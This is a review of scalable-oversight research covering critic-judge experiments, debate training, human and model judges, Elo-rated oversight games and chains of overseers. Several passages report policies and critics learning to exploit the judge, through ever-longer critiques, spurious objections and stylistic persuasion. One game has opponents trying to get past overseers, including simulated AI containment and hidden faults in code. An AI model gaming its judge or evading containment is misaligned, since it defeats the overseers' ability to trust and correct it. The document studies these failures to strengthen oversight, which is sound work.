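| Gemini 3.1 Pro (logic) | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5 / 12.5 | +14.0 | 88 → 91 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (logic) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5 / 28.8 | +15.7 | 100 → 100 |
| gpt-oss 120B (code) | gpt-oss 20B | 67.7 / 59.0 | +1.4 | 82 → 31 |
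| Qwen3.5 35B (code) | Qwen3 4B | 65.2 / 52.0 | −0.2 | 67 → 53 |

The last two changes are too small to distinguish from zero. Elasky and colleagues attribute the difference between pairs to two conditions. First, the critic has to classify answers better than the judge does from the answer alone. In the two pairs without a gain, the critic and judge were about equally good at this, so the critic had nothing to add. Second, the judge has to check the critic's claims. The gpt-oss and Qwen3 4B judges checked much less when given a critique, and tended to summarise it instead.

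A critic can help even a judge that can rarely solve the problem itself. Gemini 3 Flash solved only one puzzle in eight but gained 14 points with a critic's help. A critique can reduce a hard question to an easy one, such as whether the proposed rule fits a particular grid or whether a program fails on a particular input.

A single critique gave nearly all of the benefit because further argument seldom changes the verdict once a judge has a specific claim to check. Without the later rounds of argument, judges in the three successful pairs gave the same verdict as they did with them 94% to 99% of the time. Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong answers. The share of wrong answers that judges in these pairs accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points.

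With a critic, the successful judges scored within 3 points of the critic's accuracy but did not surpass it, so a team that trusted the critic could have used its verdict directly. A separate judge is worth having if the critic might mislead, but these experiments barely test that case, because the critics were not trained to win and more often approved wrong answers than invented faults in right ones.

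Five pairs are also too few to establish a rule. Both conditions held in three pairs and both failed in two, so the results can't show whether either condition is enough by itself. The successful pairs included the most capable models, so general ability may explain part of the difference in results. The gain for Qwen3.5 122B also depends on the wording of the judging prompt, and fell from 14.0 points to 7.3 with a simpler one. The checking rates for code come from only about 20 transcripts for each type of verdict.

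### Training against a critic

A critic that helps with fixed answers might not help once a policy learns to exploit the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested this in August 2026 by training a Gemini 2.5 Flash policy on maths problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems. The policy began slightly below that and soon passed it. The researchers kept the correct answers out of the judge's prompt and used them only to measure accuracy.

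The policy played both solver and critic. The judge read the solution and a short critique, then voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. If six votes favoured the solver, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25, so the critic gained from persuading the judge that the answer was wrong, even when it was right.

Without a critic, the policy's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while the judge's scores kept rising. With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. A policy trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic recovered 45% of the gap (2.1 of 4.7 points). This stability matters more than the extra 2.1 points, because a team without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked.

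The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its verdict to fewer than 50 words. The policy exploited this judge sooner. But when the solver could reply to the critique, training with the weakened judge produced a policy nearly as accurate as training with the normal judge and a critique alone. The reply made no difference with the normal judge, which matches Elasky and colleagues' finding about later rounds. An extra round of argument can therefore make up for some weakness in the judge. However, the weakened judge was still the same model, so it may have kept knowledge that a smaller model would lack.

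The critic can also exploit the judge. In early runs, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, so the researchers limited their length. They think debate training will produce models that exploit the judge unless such limits prevent it. They also describe a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues in which the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

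Even when a stronger model is honest and has the right verdict, it may struggle to convince a weaker judge. In a separate experiment, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues used the correct answers to train the critic. It learned to classify solutions accurately when it was scored on its own verdict, but improved only slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth. The judge may have been too hard to sway, or its verdicts too noisy.

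### When the advisers can change their minds

Debate requires each model to keep defending its answer, even after it has found a mistake in it. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two strong models with different answers instead look for the exact point on which they disagree, and either can switch sides if the other's case is better. On three sets of expert-level questions, a weak judge's accuracy was 62.1% with this method and 49.2% with debate.

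Jiang and colleagues' analysis shows how little the judge may contribute. If the judge nearly always accepts an answer on which both advisers agree, then

accuracy ≈ P(advisers agree on the right answer) + q · P(advisers still disagree)

where q is the chance that the judge picks the right side of a remaining dispute. Suppose the advisers agree on the right answer in 50% of cases, agree on a wrong one in 25% and stay divided in 25%. A judge that tosses a coin would be right 62.5% of the time. In a debate the advisers always stay divided, so the same judge would be right 50% of the time. The shares are invented, but the actual results are so close to these that the judges may have added almost nothing.

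The method works well if the advisers are honest, as Jiang and colleagues assume. If both advisers are trying to get the judge to accept the same wrong answer, they can agree on it. The method improves the advice but not the judge's ability to detect bad advice.

### How people do as judges

The final overseer may be a person, and people have their own weaknesses. Recchia and colleagues tested whether people could tell when a chatbot was wrong about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The chatbot was right on three quarters of the questions, and the participants learned that it was usually but not always right.

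In the first study, 192 people chose between two answers, questioned the chatbot and then chose again. Their second choices were right 71% of the time, less than the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the chatbot's answer. Half of the participants first read arguments for both answers. This made no clear difference overall, but these participants were more accurate on questions the chatbot got wrong. The researchers had not planned that comparison, though its result matches what Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found with model judges.

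The second study gave 106 people more time. They read GPT-4's answer to each of 48 questions and then searched the web for about 20 minutes. One group also received questions from GPT-4 that might help them check its answer. That group scored 73%, and the group without the questions scored 74%. Ten people who searched without any AI help scored 73%. People also became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A person who confirms several true statements in an answer can come to trust the false one as well.

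Their study also casts doubt on a 2022 finding by Bowman and colleagues that people working with a chatbot beat both the chatbot and people alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people did worse on factual questions when they talked to the chatbot for longer. The participants may have done well mainly by answering the questions they knew and accepting the chatbot's answer otherwise. That strategy stops working once the model can answer every question its overseer can.

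*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared people with models as judges. The judges chose between two statements about a little-known technology, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The table gives their accuracy in per cent.

| Judge | Before the debate | After |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3 | 57.6 |
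| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 | 90.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 79.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |

People who heard from a single adviser did not improve (51.3% before and 48.8% after). But the contrast between people and models is less clear than the title implies. The researchers chose participants so that about half began with a false belief about the technology, which left people far more room to improve than the models had. When the researchers used instructions to give the models true or false beliefs in the same way, the models also started near 50%, and two of the five commercial models then improved by 7 to 10 points. The three small open models (4B to 8B) never improved significantly.

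The result for people is also uncertain. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92, which would give the final 57.6% a margin of error of about 10 points, so people may have done little better than guessing after the debate. Groups of people reached 65.3% when their votes were weighted by confidence. Adding more model judges brought no similar improvement.

Debaters can also persuade people through style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read AI-written debates about detective puzzles. Changing how one side argued, without changing the facts of the case, moved verdicts 8.6 points towards that side, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers kept only debates in which the change swayed at least one model judge, so the average effect of such changes is probably smaller.

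### Oversight as a contest

Most of these studies test a few judges of fixed strength. Engels and colleagues tried to measure how oversight depends on the capability gap between an overseer and an opponent that tries to get past it. They had many models play both roles in four games, and gave each model one Elo rating as an overseer and another as an opponent. As with the story-writing policies, the difference between the two players' ratings in those roles gives the chance of winning.

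They then compared these ratings with a model's general ability g, for which they used its rating on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on human votes. They propose that skill E at a game has two plateaus with a straight slope between them:

- E = E₁ if g is at most g₁
- E = E₁ + α(g − g₁) if g is between g₁ and g₂
- E = E₂ if g is at least g₂

When a model's general ability is below g₁, it is too weak to play the game at all, so small improvements don't help. Above g₂, it already plays as well as anyone can. Between g₁ and g₂, each extra point of general ability adds α points of skill at the game. If α is 0.5, for example, a model that is 100 points better in general is 50 points better at the game. The researchers saw all three stages in a simple counting game that has a perfect strategy. In the oversight games, straight or flat lines were mostly enough to describe the relationship between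 general ability and skill.

The slopes show whether general progress favours the overseer. In a debate game and in a simulated attempt to contain an AI, stronger models were better overseers but no better as opponents. In Mafia, a party game with one hidden impostor, both roles improved, but overseers improved faster. In a test of finding hidden faults in code, opponents improved faster because stronger models more often produced a fault that worked. Their working faults were no harder to detect.

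Recchia and colleagues object that the debate questions were equally hard throughout. A stronger judge may have known more of the answers, so its higher rating doesn't show that it evaluated arguments better. The favourable slope could disappear on questions that no available judge can answer.

### Chains of overseers

If a trusted model cannot realistically oversee a much stronger one directly, it could oversee a slightly stronger model, which would then oversee the next. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Every step has to succeed, so they calculate the overall chance of success by multiplying the chances for each step. Adding a step makes each one easier but creates another chance to fail.

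Take one of the settings in their paper. The target model is 500 points stronger than the first overseer in general ability, and each of those points adds one point of skill in either role. The game itself favours overseers, so that between two equally capable models the overseer has a 200-point advantage. In a single step, the overseer is therefore 500 − 200 = 300 points behind, and its chance of success is

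1 / (1 + 10^(300/400)) = 15%

With one model placed halfway, each overseer faces an opponent only 250 points stronger in general ability and is 50 points behind in the game. Each has a 43% chance of succeeding, and the chance that both succeed is 0.43 × 0.43 = 18%.

| Steps | Overseer's position in each game | Success per step | Success of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 points behind | 15% | 15% |
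| 2 | 50 points behind | 43% | 18% |
| 3 | 33 points ahead | 55% | 16% |
| 4 | 75 points ahead | 61% | 14% |

The best chain here has two steps, and it still fails four times out of five. If the game favoured overseers by 500 points instead of 200, the best chain would have three steps and succeed 66% of the time, compared with 50% for direct oversight. A chain helps a lot only when the task already gives overseers a large advantage.

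Engels and colleagues used the fitted lines to estimate the best possible chain in each game, for a target 400 points stronger than the first overseer.

| Game | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Hidden faults in code | 10.0% |
| Simulated containment | 9.4% |

Debate has a far higher estimated win rate than the rest, but a judge guessing at random would win 50% of the time. The estimates generally fall further as the gap between the judge and the stronger model grows.

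The figures are rough. Multiplying the chances assumes that the steps are independent. If each of two steps succeeds 43% of the time, the chance that both succeed could be anything from 0 to 43%, depending on how the failures overlap. The calculation also assumes that a model can be trusted as the next overseer once the previous one has beaten it in a game. The opponents were told to play a role, and a model trained to deceive might behave differently. Chatbot Arena also measures what people like, which is an imperfect guide to ability.

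### What today's small judges can show

Researchers can measure success only on questions whose answers someone knows. They can hide those answers from the judge to compare methods and discover how they fail. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues add that ambiguous tasks may be harder than maths, because a judge may find it more difficult to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one.

Small judges today lack knowledge, and they often can't apply a clear criterion or compare an answer with a reference. A future overseer, human or model, might be careful and skilled but lack the knowledge to judge a much stronger model's work. A 4B judge's failure to check a critique is therefore weak evidence of how such an overseer would perform. Failures caused by missing knowledge are more relevant. For example, Krumdick and colleagues found that even GPT-4o judged poorly on questions it had answered wrongly.

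It is also unclear whether oversight depends more on the gap between judge and policy or on the judge's own ability. Gemini 3 Flash gained far more from a critic than Qwen3 4B did, even though its solve rate was much further below its partner's, so the gap does not seem to be the only factor. Gemma 7B did not benefit from debate, which also suggests that a judge needs a minimum level of ability, like the lower plateau in Engels and colleagues' formula. Future overseers will probably be well above that minimum on today's tasks, but they will have to judge harder ones.

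How closely these experiments resemble future oversight depends on whether people or models do the overseeing. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues point out that their judge and policy have similar designs and training data, while a person overseeing a superhuman model could fail in quite different ways. The experiments are a closer match if each generation of models judges the next. But related models tend to share mistakes, and a judge can't catch an error it would make itself.

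Most of the advisers in these experiments were also fairly honest. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues note that developers had trained the debater models to be honest, which may have made them worse at defending wrong answers. A method that fails with such advisers is unlikely to work with deceptive models, and one that succeeds still needs to be tested on them.
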